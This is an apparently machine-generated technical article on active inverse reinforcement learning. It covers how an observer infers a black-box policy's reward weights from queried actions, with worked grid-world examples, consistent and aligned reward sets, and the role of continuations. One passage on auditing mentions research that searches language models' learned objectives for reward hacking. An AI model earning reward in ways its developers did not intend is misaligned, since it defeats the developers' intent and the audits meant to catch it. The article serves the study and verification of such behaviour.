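# Choosing states at which to query a black-box policy in order to infer its unknown reward

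## What does the observer know, and what can it ask?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a decision-maker's goal from its behaviour. The goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, and the evidence is a record of which actions the decision-maker took in which situations. In the active version, the observer gathers this evidence by picking a situation, asking what the decision-maker would do there, and using the reply to pick the next situation. Each question may take an expert's time or a run of a simulator, so much of the research is about how to ask few of them.

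The decision-maker is a black-box policy, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program. The observer can see the policy's actions on request but cannot read its reward, values or inner workings.

### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state s describes the current situation fully enough that knowing earlier states would not help predict what comes next. In each state the policy takes an action a, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of moving to each next state s′. The reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

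A policy π gives each action a probability in each state; many policies put all the probability on one action. The value of a policy at s is the discounted reward it collects on average from there:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy π makes every later choice. Those later choices are the continuation. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and all of them share the same values, V* and Q*, which satisfy

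Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q* in the state at hand. Several actions can tie.

A small grid world makes this concrete. It has six cells:

| A: plain | B: mud | C: goal |
|---|---|---|
| D: plain | E: plain | F: plain |

Each action moves the agent one cell up, down, left or right, never off the grid, and always succeeds. The process ends at C, which gives its reward once. The discount factor is 0.9.

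### Linear rewards and feature counts

Most work on choosing queries assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of features of state s and w is the vector of reward weights. In the grid, the features are the three kinds of terrain, and the true weights are −1 for plain ground, −2 for mud and 10 for the goal.

The assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that the features can be complicated non-linear functions of the state, including ones learned by a neural network. If the set of states is finite, an observer can represent any reward by giving each state its own feature, but must then infer one unknown weight per state.

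Linearity lets the weights come out of the sum. The Q-value becomes

Q^π(s, a) = w·Φ_π(s, a), where Φ_π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

and the expectation starts with action a in state s and continues with π. The entries of Φ_π(s, a) are the feature counts. Take cell A. Moving right leads through the mud to the goal, with counts of 1 for plain ground, 0.9 for mud and 0.81 for the goal. Moving down and going round by D, E and F gives 3.439, 0 and 0.656. Under the true weights the two routes are worth 5.30 and 3.12, so an optimal policy goes through the mud.

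The feature counts do not include the weights w, so an observer who knows the transitions and the continuation can calculate the counts without knowing the reward. The observer can therefore use an action as evidence about w.

### Where the problem comes from

Kalman posed a closely related problem, inverse optimal control, in 1964. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, stated the problem in its present form, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They also gave three algorithms, two that start from the whole policy and one that needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. All three face what Ng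 and Russell call degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards explains the same behaviour.

Economists had been working on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this work alongside inverse reinforcement learning and find that the two fields independently arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips.

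*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced the active version, in which the observer chooses the states to query. The standard setting has changed little since. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and features, but not w. It assumes that the policy is optimal for some w, though Lopes and colleagues assumed only that better actions are more likely.

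The assumption that a policy is optimal for some reward weights w excludes no policy by itself, as Brown and colleagues note, because every policy is optimal when all the weights are zero. The observer therefore has to assume separately that w is not zero.

### Four kinds of access

The observer can query a black-box policy only for actions, which limits what it can learn from each query. If it could query R(s) directly, each value would give a linear equation in w, so it would need at most as many queries as there are features. In the grid, three queries, one per terrain, would determine the reward. An action normally gives only an inequality, because it shows that the chosen move is at least as good as the alternatives.

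The smallest request is for one sampled action in one chosen state. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) remark in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the policy is perfectly optimal, one sampled action from each state is enough to determine an optimal policy. These samples don't show whether some other action would have been equally good. Without the assumption of optimality, sampled actions never determine an optimal policy with certainty, which Brown and colleagues prove using a policy that acts at random. A policy that tosses a coin at cell A will move right ten times in a row with probability 1/1024, and the probability of such a run stays above zero for any finite number of samples.

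Access to the action probabilities removes that doubt, since the observer can see every action that the policy might take. If an optimal policy gives two actions positive probability, their Q-values must be equal, so the observer gets an equation, where seeing a single action would have given an inequality. With a softened policy, which favours better actions without always taking the best, the probabilities also indicate how much better one action is than another. However, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), a paper on the interfaces through which AI agents act, shows that such probabilities determine only the differences between action scores within one state. Each score also combines long-term value with a reference policy, a built-in tendency towards some actions. An agent may therefore send several clicks at once because doing so works better, or only because the reference policy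 already favoured it.

A trajectory is a run of states and actions. The observer chooses the starting state, and the policy and chance determine the rest. Trajectories are a natural choice for some tasks, because a person can more easily drive for a while in a simulator than label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compared trajectory queries with single-state queries in grid worlds where trajectories averaged 8.8 steps. The observer learned more from one trajectory than from one single-state answer, but it learned even more when the same number of steps was spent on separately chosen states. In a grid with only three unknown terrain weights, the disadvantage of asking about one state at a time mostly vanished, apparently because a few states held nearly all the information. The better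 choice therefore depends on how much time and effort each kind of query takes.

The last kind of access is to the whole policy, meaning its action in every state. In the six-cell grid, the policy moves right at A, B, D and E, and up at F. Lopes and colleagues consider this kind of access impractical beyond a few dozen states. It is still the natural benchmark because no set of single-action queries in the same environment can reveal more about an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

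### Which states are worth a question

Suppose the observer knows that the reward is −1 for plain ground and 10 for the goal, and that the reward for mud is between −10 and 0. An optimal policy moves up at F and right at B whatever the reward for mud, so querying either cell would tell the observer nothing. At E, two equally long routes lead to the goal, one over mud and one over plain ground. If the policy moves right, taking the plain route, the reward for mud is at most −1. A query at D adds nothing to the one at E. At A, avoiding the mud requires a longer detour. If the policy moves right, through the mud, the reward for mud is at least −4.42, the value at which the two routes tie. Together, these answers from E and A place the reward for mud between −4.42 and −1.

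A reward-relevant state is one where the policy's answer can rule out weights that its answers at other states leave open. In this example, A and E qualify only because of what the observer knew at the start. If it had already known that mud was worth between −4 and 0, it could have predicted the answer at A, and if it had known that mud was worth less than −2, the answer at E would have ruled out nothing more. If the weights for plain ground and the goal were also unknown, the tipping point at A would depend on them.

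Which states are informative depends on the weights that the observer is trying to learn, and this circularity is central to the subject. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) face it in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the observer chooses among environments rather than states. Their measure of a query's informativeness depends on the true weights. An estimate can replace those weights only once it is reasonably good, so their method begins with a warm-up that goes through the environments in turn, regardless of informativeness. They note that other kinds of active statistical estimation have the same difficulty and use the same remedy.

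Lopes and colleagues also start with some data that the observer did not select. They use it to compute a probability distribution over rewards, query the state where that distribution leaves the policy's action most uncertain, update the distribution, and repeat. It is right to track uncertainty about the action, because uncertainty about the reward can be large in a state where it makes no difference, as in their example of a state with only one available action.

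### Three aims

How much the observer has to learn depends on what it wants the answer for. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a number. For each use of a reward they define a loss L(r, x), the harm done by choosing x when the true reward is r. The uninformativeness of the evidence for that use is

min over x of max over r of L(r, x),

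where r ranges over every reward that the evidence still allows. It is the worst-case loss after the observer has made the safest choice open to it.

Recovering the weights is the most demanding aim. After the queries at A and E, the observer's safest guess for mud is the midpoint, −2.71, which may be off by as much as 1.71. No further query in this grid can reduce that maximum error. This aim is attractive for AI alignment because an auditor can inspect a recovered reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to find out what they implicitly optimise, and returns a distribution over objectives because a single estimate would be overconfident. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the objective that a language model learned from human feedback and searches it for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend.

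Predicting the policy elsewhere can require much less information. In the six-cell grid, the observer can already predict every move without knowing what mud is worth, because all the weights it has not ruled out lead to the same moves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) builds on a similar fact. Its algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own reward, though it may never recover that reward. Changing the environment can make the remaining weights lead to different moves. If the grid gains a column, so that two muddy cells lie between A and the goal and the bottom row has four plain cells, the tipping point at A becomes −2.62, which is inside the range that the observer could not narrow. The observer may then lose up to 3.08 in value if it chooses the mud, or up to 2.77 if it chooses the detour.

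Economists care about this aim for the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes. These taxes had hardly varied, so the researchers could not learn the effect of a cut from past data. Instead, they estimated buyers' preferences and computed the effect from those. In alignment, the untried cases often matter most, since the risky situations in which a system most needs to behave reliably may be rare in any record of ordinary behaviour.

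The third aim is to check the policy against a reward that the observer already holds, which Brown and colleagues compare to a driving test. A policy passes if its value under the observer's reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible in every state. The policy's own reward weights do not matter. This also removes the circularity, because the observer can use its own weights to work out in advance which states will separate good policies from bad ones. If the observer may design the environments and see the whole policy in each, Brown and colleagues prove that two environments are enough for the check, whereas the known method for learning the reward needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of states and with the precision required.

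A developer or a regulator could use such a test before a system's release without determining what the system optimises. The test certifies behaviour only in the environments it covers. A policy that assigns mud a reward of −4 passes because it makes the same moves in the six-cell grid as one that assigns −2, but it takes the detour in the wider grid.

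## What does a complete optimal policy reveal about the reward weights?

An observer who knows what an optimal policy does in every state can work out exactly which sets of reward weights would make that policy optimal. There are usually infinitely many, and doubling or halving every weight in one set gives another. The policy therefore gives information about the signs and relative sizes of the weights, but not their overall scale.

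### From actions to inequalities

Suppose that an optimal policy π takes action a in state s, and let b be any other action. Since a is an optimal choice,

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b).

No continuation is better than π, so Q* equals Q^π, and the observer can write each side as the weights times the feature counts:

w·Φ_π(s, a) ≥ w·Φ_π(s, b)

w·(Φ_π(s, a) − Φ_π(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The last line is a half-space constraint. The observer knows the whole policy, and so the continuation, and can therefore calculate the difference in brackets. The weights that make the left side zero form a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. The true weights must lie on this boundary or on one side of it. Each state gives one such constraint per alternative action.

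The inequalities are also sufficient. If w satisfies them all, the agent never gains by departing from π for one step and then returning to it. V^π therefore satisfies the equation that defines the optimal values, which has only one solution, so π is optimal under w. The consistent reward set is thus exactly the set of weights that satisfy every inequality. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) calls this set the behavioural equivalence class, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls it the feasible set.

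### Ng and Russell's matrix form

Ng and Russell characterised the set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* with one matrix inequality for each action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R is a column vector with one reward per state. Row s of P_a gives the probability of each next state after taking action a in state s, and row s of P_π gives the same probabilities for the action the policy chooses in s. I is the identity matrix, and the inequality applies to every entry.

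In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) expand the inverse as I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, with one term for each time step. The inverse's entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π. Multiplying the inverse by R gives the value V^π of each state. Multiplying V^π on the left by P_π − P_a then gives, for each state, the average value of the next state under the policy's action minus its average value under a.

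The reward of the current state doesn't appear in this comparison because the agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, as Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show. The discount factor also cancels if it is above zero, because it multiplies both sides. For a linear reward, the observer replaces R with Fw, where F has one row of features per state. The matrices that multiply w then give the coefficients of every constraint.

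### The six-cell grid

Brown and Niekum work through a grid that is almost the mirror image of the one with the mud. The goal is now the top left cell, and it has no special reward. It counts as an ordinary white cell, and the process ends there after the agent has collected its reward once. The only features are white, with weight w₀, and shaded, with weight w₁. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The observer sees this policy:

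| white: end | shaded: left | white: down |
|---|---|---|
| **white: up** | **white: left** | **white: left** |

The choice at the top right is the interesting one. The policy goes down and round through the bottom row, visiting five white cells, though it could have reached the end in two moves through the shaded cell. The feature counts for the detour are

white: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.0951; shaded: 0.

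The direct route visits white, shaded and white, so its counts are

white: 1 + 0.81 = 1.81; shaded: 0.9.

Since the policy prefers the detour,

4.0951w₀ ≥ 1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁

2.2851w₀ ≥ 0.9w₁

w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀.

The matrix form gives the same coefficients by comparing the next cells. The policy's counts are 3.439 white and 0 shaded from the bottom right cell, and 0.9 white and 1 shaded from the shaded cell. The differences are 2.539 for white and −1 for shaded.

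The policy's action at the bottom left shows that w₀, the reward for white cells, is not positive. Moving up from there ends the process with a white count of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Bumping into the wall once and then moving up gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The policy moves up immediately, so 1.9w₀ ≥ 2.71w₀, which requires w₀ ≤ 0.

The five cells where the agent has a choice give 15 inequalities in all. Twelve of them reduce to w₀ ≤ 0. The other three say that w₁ is at most 2.539w₀, w₀ and 0.1w₀, and since w₀ is not positive, the limit of 2.539w₀ is the strictest. The consistent reward set is therefore

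w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀.

If the penalty for a white cell is 1, the penalty for a shaded cell is at least 2.539. The policy gives no upper limit, because an agent that already avoids shaded cells wherever it can would behave the same if the penalty were larger.

Weights in the set can also give different rankings of the policies other than the optimal one, as *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out for inverse reinforcement learning in general. For example, weights of −1 and −3 make the detour optimal, and so do weights of −1 and −10. Staying on white cells for ever is worth −10 under both pairs. The direct route from the top right is better than that under the first pair, at −4.51, but worse under the second, at −10.81.

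### From a cone to a polytope

Each constraint compares a linear function of w with zero, so a weight vector that satisfies it still does when multiplied by a positive number. Adding two such vectors gives another that satisfies it. The weight vectors that satisfy every constraint therefore form a convex cone. In the grid, this cone is a wedge with its tip at the origin and edges through (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539), where w₀ is the first coordinate.

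The cone is unbounded, though Brown and colleagues call it a polytope, a word that usually means a bounded shape. The observer can bound the weights without excluding any behaviour, because rescaling them doesn't change which policies are optimal. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) restricts every weight to the range from −1 to 1. In the grid, this leaves a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1), which covers about 5% of the square of weights that were possible before the observer saw the policy.

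Normalising w narrows the set further by keeping only one vector in each direction. If the absolute values of the two weights must sum to 1, the triangle shrinks to the line segment from (0, −1) to (−0.283, −0.717). This also removes the zero vector, which the box allows.

The cone has a geometric counterpart in the space of policies. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted fractions of time it spends in each state. The points that policies can achieve form a polytope. A reward is a direction in the same space, and every reward has at least one optimal policy at a corner of the polytope.

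The same picture works with feature counts. For an agent that starts at the top right of the grid, the achievable counts of white and shaded cells fill a four-sided figure. Its corners are the detour at (4.10, 0), the direct route at (1.81, 0.9), staying on the shaded cell for ever at (1, 9), and staying on white cells for ever at (10, 0). The detour's neighbouring corners are the direct route and staying on white. The detour is at least as good as the direct route when w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, and at least as good as staying on white when w₀ ≤ 0. These two inequalities define the consistent reward set. A blunt corner is optimal for a narrower range of directions than a sharp one, so the observer learns more from a policy at a blunt corner.

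### Zero weights and ties

The set of reward weights consistent with the policy always contains w = 0, which the observer must exclude by assumption. The other problematic weights lie on the boundary of the cone, where at least one constraint holds with equality and the policy's action ties with another.

With weights (0, −1), white cells have zero reward. The observed policy is optimal, but so is one that stays at the top right forever. With weights (−1, −2.539), the detour and the direct route are equally good. Seeing one action per state does not help the observer rule out such weights. If the policy mixed the two routes, and the observer could see this, the inequality would become the equation w₁ = 2.539w₀ and fix the weights up to scale.

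An observer who plans with the recovered weights can lose value if those weights make another policy tie with the observed one. Suppose the true weights are −1 and −4, so that the detour is worth −4.10. A planner that uses (0, −1) may stay at the top right for ever, which is worth −10 under the true weights, and one that uses (−1, −2.539) may take the direct route, worth −5.41. Both pairs lie on the boundary of the set and neither gives a constant reward, so they contradict Brown and Niekum's statement that any weights in the set whose reward is not constant across states lead to no loss of value under the true reward. The statement holds if the planner breaks ties in favour of the observed policy, but the weights alone do not determine how it breaks them.

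Ng and Russell addressed degeneracy by selecting the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Their linear program, which Komanduru and Honorio restate, adds up the gaps in value between the policy's action and the best alternative in each state. It then subtracts λ times the total absolute reward, where λ ≥ 0 is a penalty the observer chooses. Each reward must stay within a fixed bound. Otherwise the program might have no maximum, because doubling the weights doubles the objective.

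This program does not reliably avoid ties. In the six-cell grid, with a bound of 1 and λ below about 0.32, it selects (−0.394, −1), which makes the two routes from the top right tie. This happens because the objective sums the gaps over cells, and larger gaps in other cells more than make up for the zero gap in this one. With λ between about 0.32 and 0.59, the program selects (−0.313, −1), which is inside the cone. With a heavier penalty, it returns the zero vector.

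Komanduru and Honorio instead require every gap to be at least 1 and minimise the total absolute reward. In the grid, their method gives the weights (−1.52, −4.87), which make every action of the policy strictly the best. The requirement rules out zero weights and ties, but it can be met only if some reward makes the policy strictly optimal.

That is not true of every policy. Suppose a policy goes down from the top right, left to the bottom middle, and then up through the shaded cell. It finishes immediately from the bottom left, so w₀ ≤ 0. It moves up at the bottom middle, so w₁ ≥ w₀, and it does not take the direct route, so w₁ ≤ 9.1w₀. Only zero weights satisfy all three conditions. Another policy might leave the shaded cell for the goal at once but move back and forth forever between the bottom left and bottom middle cells. White cells must then be worth exactly zero, so non-zero weights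 can explain the policy, but only with ties. Komanduru and Honorio warn that when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, a small error can make such a policy look strictly optimal or impossible to explain.

### The aligned reward polytope

Ties are a particular problem for an observer who wants to check a policy against a reward R that it already holds. Brown and colleagues ask when an agent that optimises some other reward R′ is certain to behave well under R. Let OPT(R) be the set of all optimal policies under R. The agent might follow any member of OPT(R′), so it is certain to behave optimally only if

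OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

The rewards R′ that meet this condition form the aligned reward set. A reward can belong to the consistent reward set without being aligned, because consistency requires only that one policy be optimal under both rewards. Zero weights meet this weaker condition, even though every policy is optimal under them.

Brown and colleagues therefore use strict inequalities. Let π be an optimal policy under R, let a be any action that R makes optimal in state s, and let b be any action that it does not. The aligned reward polytope contains the weights w′ for which

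w′·(Φ_π(s, a) − Φ_π(s, b)) > 0

for every such s, a and b. Equality would let the agent choose b, which R counts as a mistake. Two actions that are both optimal under R need no inequality between them, since the agent may take either. If the observer's weights are −1 and −4 in the six-cell grid, the polytope is w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀, which is the cone without its edges. Like the cone, it has no outer limit until the observer bounds the weights.

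These inequalities guarantee alignment. When Q-values for R′ are calculated with π as the continuation, every action that π avoids has a strictly lower Q-value than the actions it takes, so π is optimal under R′. These Q-values are therefore the optimal Q-values for R′, and the strict inequalities apply to them. Any policy that is optimal under R′ must then avoid every action b that R counts as a mistake, so it is also optimal under R.

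The opening step is valid when R makes only one action optimal in each state. If several are optimal, π may choose one that is poor under R′, and the argument can fail. Suppose the observer's weights are −1 for both kinds of cell, so all shortest routes are optimal. From the bottom middle and the bottom right, moving left and moving up are equally good. If π always moves up in those two cells, the weights (−1, −5) satisfy every strict inequality. At the top right, for example, moving left leads to a cell worth −5.90, while moving down leads to one worth −6.68 because π would come back up from the bottom right and cross the shaded cell anyway. An agent that really had the weights (−1, −5) would instead continue along the bottom row, a detour worth −4.10 to the observer, compared with −2.71 for the direct route.

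Letting π choose evenly between tied actions removes this counterexample, but others remain. When R leaves no ties, the proof holds, and the strict inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. An agent is certain to follow the observer's optimal policy only if its own weights make every action of that policy strictly the best. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a matching result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which strict inequalities make the observed policy the only optimal one.

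## What does the action at a single state reveal?

Querying the policy at one state reveals one action. The half-space constraints for that action depend on feature counts, which depend on what the policy does afterwards. The query doesn't reveal those later actions, and the chosen action's whole advantage may come from them.

Statements of the theory often omit that the constraint from a single action also depends on the policy followed afterwards. Brown and Niekum give constraints for a set of demonstrated state-action pairs, but they calculate the feature counts by following the demonstrator's policy after each pair. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, object that a learner can build such constraints only if it knows the policy or can sample from it, and that this is often unrealistic.

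### One answer, two explanations

Suppose that action a leads to a later choice between two outcomes, one with feature counts (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Action b leads, after the same delay, to an outcome with counts (0.6, 0.6). Because the delays are equal, discounting shrinks both sides by the same factor and drops out. Let the weights be non-negative and sum to 1, so that w₂ = 1 − w₁. Then b is worth 0.6 whatever the weights are, while a is worth w₁ or 1 − w₁, whichever is larger, since an optimal policy will pick the better outcome when it gets there. The policy can therefore take a only if

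max(w₁, 1 − w₁) ≥ 0.6, which means w₁ ≥ 0.6 or w₁ ≤ 0.4.

If it takes b, then 0.4 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.6.

Answer b leaves one interval, but answer a leaves two with a gap between them. An observer who averaged the remaining weights would get w₁ = 0.5, in the middle of the gap. Asking about the later choice as well solves this problem. If the policy picks (1, 0) there, w₁ is at least 0.5, so only the interval from 0.6 to 1 remains.

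In general, the weights that fit answer a at state s are those for which

max over σ of w·Φ_σ(s, a) ≥ max over τ of w·Φ_τ(s, b) for every alternative b,

where σ and τ range over all possible continuations. This holds if at least one continuation σ after a is as good as every continuation after every alternative. For a fixed σ, that is a list of linear inequalities, and the weights satisfying them form a convex cone. Since the observer does not know σ, it must keep the union of these cones, which need not be convex. Not knowing what would follow the rejected actions does no such damage, because it only makes each list longer. In the example, answer b requires both w₁ ≤ 0.6 and 1 − w₁ ≤ 0.6, whereas answer a requires only one of two inequalities.

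The same thing happens in the six-cell grid with the shaded cell. Suppose the observer queries only the top right cell, and the policy moves left into the shaded cell. With weights of −1 for white and −2 for shaded, the policy is taking a shortcut to the end, for a return of −3.61 rather than −4.10 by the detour. With weights of 1 and 1.5, it enters the shaded cell to stay there forever. The average of these two pairs is (0, −0.25), and a policy with those weights would never enter the shaded cell, because staying on white earns 0. The answer "left" means that w₁ ≥ 2.539w₀ or w₁ ≥ w₀. The union of these two half-planes covers more than half of the plane but not all of it, so it cannot be convex.

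A query at the shaded cell distinguishes between the two explanations. If the policy continues to the end, then w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ lies between 2.539w₀ and 0.1w₀. If it stays, w₁ is at least w₀ and at least 0.1w₀. In each case, the set of possible weights is convex.

The answer "down" at the top right happens to leave a convex set of weights, w₁ ≤ w₀ and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. This set is still larger than the one the complete policy gives. It includes the weights (1, 0), under which the policy would remain on white cells forever and going down would be as good as staying put.

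Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the set for a partly observed policy in the same way. A reward belongs to the set if some complete policy agrees with the observed actions and is optimal under that reward. With four actions and 20 unqueried states, the policy can be completed in about a trillion ways.

Many of those completions may not be optimal under any admissible reward. The number that could be optimal depends on the discount factor. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) shows this for rewards under which a given action in each state has the highest immediate reward. At a discount factor of 0, only the policy that takes those actions is optimal, and the continuation is irrelevant. As the discount factor approaches 1, the number of policies that could be optimal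 rises, under mild conditions, to at least (|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1) × |S|, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With six states and four actions, that is at least 1,458 of the 4,096 possible policies.

### What a wrong guess costs

If an observer fills in the continuation from its current estimate of the weights, it can rule out the true ones. Suppose the true w₁ is 0.2, so the policy takes a and would later pick (0, 1). An observer whose estimate is 0.7 expects it to pick (1, 0) and wrongly concludes that w₁ ≥ 0.6. Adding more constraints can't undo this error. If the observer later asks about the second choice, it will find that no weights fit all the answers, but it may never ask. Assuming a random continuation is no safer. Action a then has counts (0.5, 0.5), and the constraint becomes 0.5 ≥ 0.6, which no weights satisfy.

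Wrongly guessing the policy's action at a single state can rule out the true reward. Suppose the true weights in the grid are −1 and −4, and the policy moves down from the top right to take the long way round. The observer guesses the route correctly except at the bottom middle, where it expects the policy to move up through the shaded cell. This error changes the inferred constraint from w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ to w₁ ≤ 9.1w₀, which excludes the true weights. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* calls the set of consistent rewards "unstable" because changing the expert's action in one state can shrink the set from a continuum to a single reward, or do the reverse.

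The observer has to be right about how the policy continues after the chosen action, but not after a rejected one. If a was the optimal choice, then a followed by the policy's real continuation is at least as good as b followed by anything, so the observer can attach any continuation to b and still get a true inequality, though possibly a weak one. If the policy chose b in the two-outcome example, an observer who wrongly expected a to lead to (1, 0) would correctly learn that w₁ ≤ 0.6 but miss the lower limit of 0.4.

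### Finding the continuation

The simplest remedy is to learn the policy everywhere, which takes one query per state if the policy is deterministic. The observer can then calculate the feature counts exactly from

Φ_π(s) = φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Φ_π(s′),

where Φ_π(s) stands for the counts when the policy also chooses the first action. There is one such equation per state and feature. This suits Brown and Niekum's problem, in which a teacher chooses examples of its own policy and so knows that policy already. For an observer trying to save queries, it defeats the purpose.

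Rollouts take less computation when there are many states. For each action, the observer places the agent in state s in a simulator, forces that action, lets the policy act from then on, and adds up the discounted features. Stopping the rollout after T steps leaves out a share γ^T of the total discount weight, where γ is the discount factor. Leaving out just under 1% takes 44 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 459 steps at 0.99.

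If each feature lies between 0 and 1, stopping after 44 steps lowers each feature count by at most 0.097. The observer should allow for this by replacing the zero in each half-space constraint with −0.097. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, this guarantees that the constraints don't exclude the true weights.

Rolling out four actions for 44 steps takes 172 queries to the policy, since the observer forces the first action each time. The observer needs to query a deterministic policy only once for each state the rollouts visit, though in the six-cell grid those queries reveal the whole policy. If chance affects the policy or the environment, the observer has to average many rollouts. For a feature count that can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound, guarantees an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 18,400 rollouts. Counts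 that vary less require far fewer rollouts.

Since any continuation will do for a rejected action, the observer can save most of this work by rolling out only the chosen action and calculating the returns of the alternatives itself. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove a closely related result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. A reward makes the expert optimal from its starting states exactly when, in each state the expert visits, its action is at least as good as every alternative, however the policy is completed in the states it doesn't visit. Each completion gives a convex set of rewards, so the set of rewards that meet the condition for every completion is also convex. The observer must know the expert's action in every state the expert can reach, but not in the others.

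A linear program can check all the alternatives at once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) derives one for a demonstrator whose discounted visits to each state and action are known. For a rollout that starts in s with action a, the same idea introduces an unknown number v(s′) for each state and requires

v(s′) ≥ w·φ(s′) + γ Σ P(s″ | s′, b) v(s″) for every state s′ and action b,

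v(s) ≤ w·Φ_π(s, a).

The first line requires v to be at least the optimal value in every state. The second can then hold only if taking a at s and then following the observed continuation achieves the optimal value at s. Both lines are jointly linear in w and v, so the weights that satisfy them form a convex set.

### Planning instead of asking

The observer can also avoid asking about the continuation by sampling candidate weights, computing an optimal policy for each, and discarding the weights under which the observed action is not optimal. Each candidate's optimal policy supplies its continuation, so the remaining set need not be convex. In the two-outcome example, if the candidates are w₁ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, answer a eliminates only w₁ = 0.5.

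Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, did this with 2,500 candidate rewards in a grid of 441 cells. They computed every candidate's value function in advance and reused it after each answer. They multiplied each candidate's probability by the chance that it would produce the observed answer, which they took to be proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), rather than discarding candidates. A larger α means more confidence that the answer is optimal, and a very large α has the same effect as discarding candidates.

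This method requires planning for every candidate, and the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of weights. Trying 21 values for each of eight weights means solving about 38 billion decision problems. Random sampling avoids the full grid, but the sample will almost never include the true weights. If the set of weights still consistent with the observed actions is thin, every sampled candidate may be ruled out.

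Lopes and Melo propose making the state values the unknowns, in place of the rewards. The answer a at s then says that

Σ (P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)) v(s′) ≥ ε for every alternative b,

where ε is a small margin. This is linear and needs no continuation. The observer recovers the reward of each state afterwards as its value minus γ times the best expected value of the next state. That last step contains the maximum that caused the trouble in the first place. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of a few features, the non-convexity comes back with it.

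Values also leave much undetermined at states the observer has not queried. In a five-state example from Lopes and Melo, the true reward is 1 at state 3, 2 at state 5 and zero elsewhere. The observer queries only state 2, where the policy heads for state 5 rather than state 4. Their linear program favours high values, so it returns a reward of 1 everywhere except state 4, where the reward is slightly lower. Under that reward, both actions at state 1 are equally good, although one is better under the true reward. They also prove that for any incomplete set of answers, there are two environments in which learners given the same answers end up with different policies. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* illustrates this with two environments that differ only in where the actions lead from one unqueried state.

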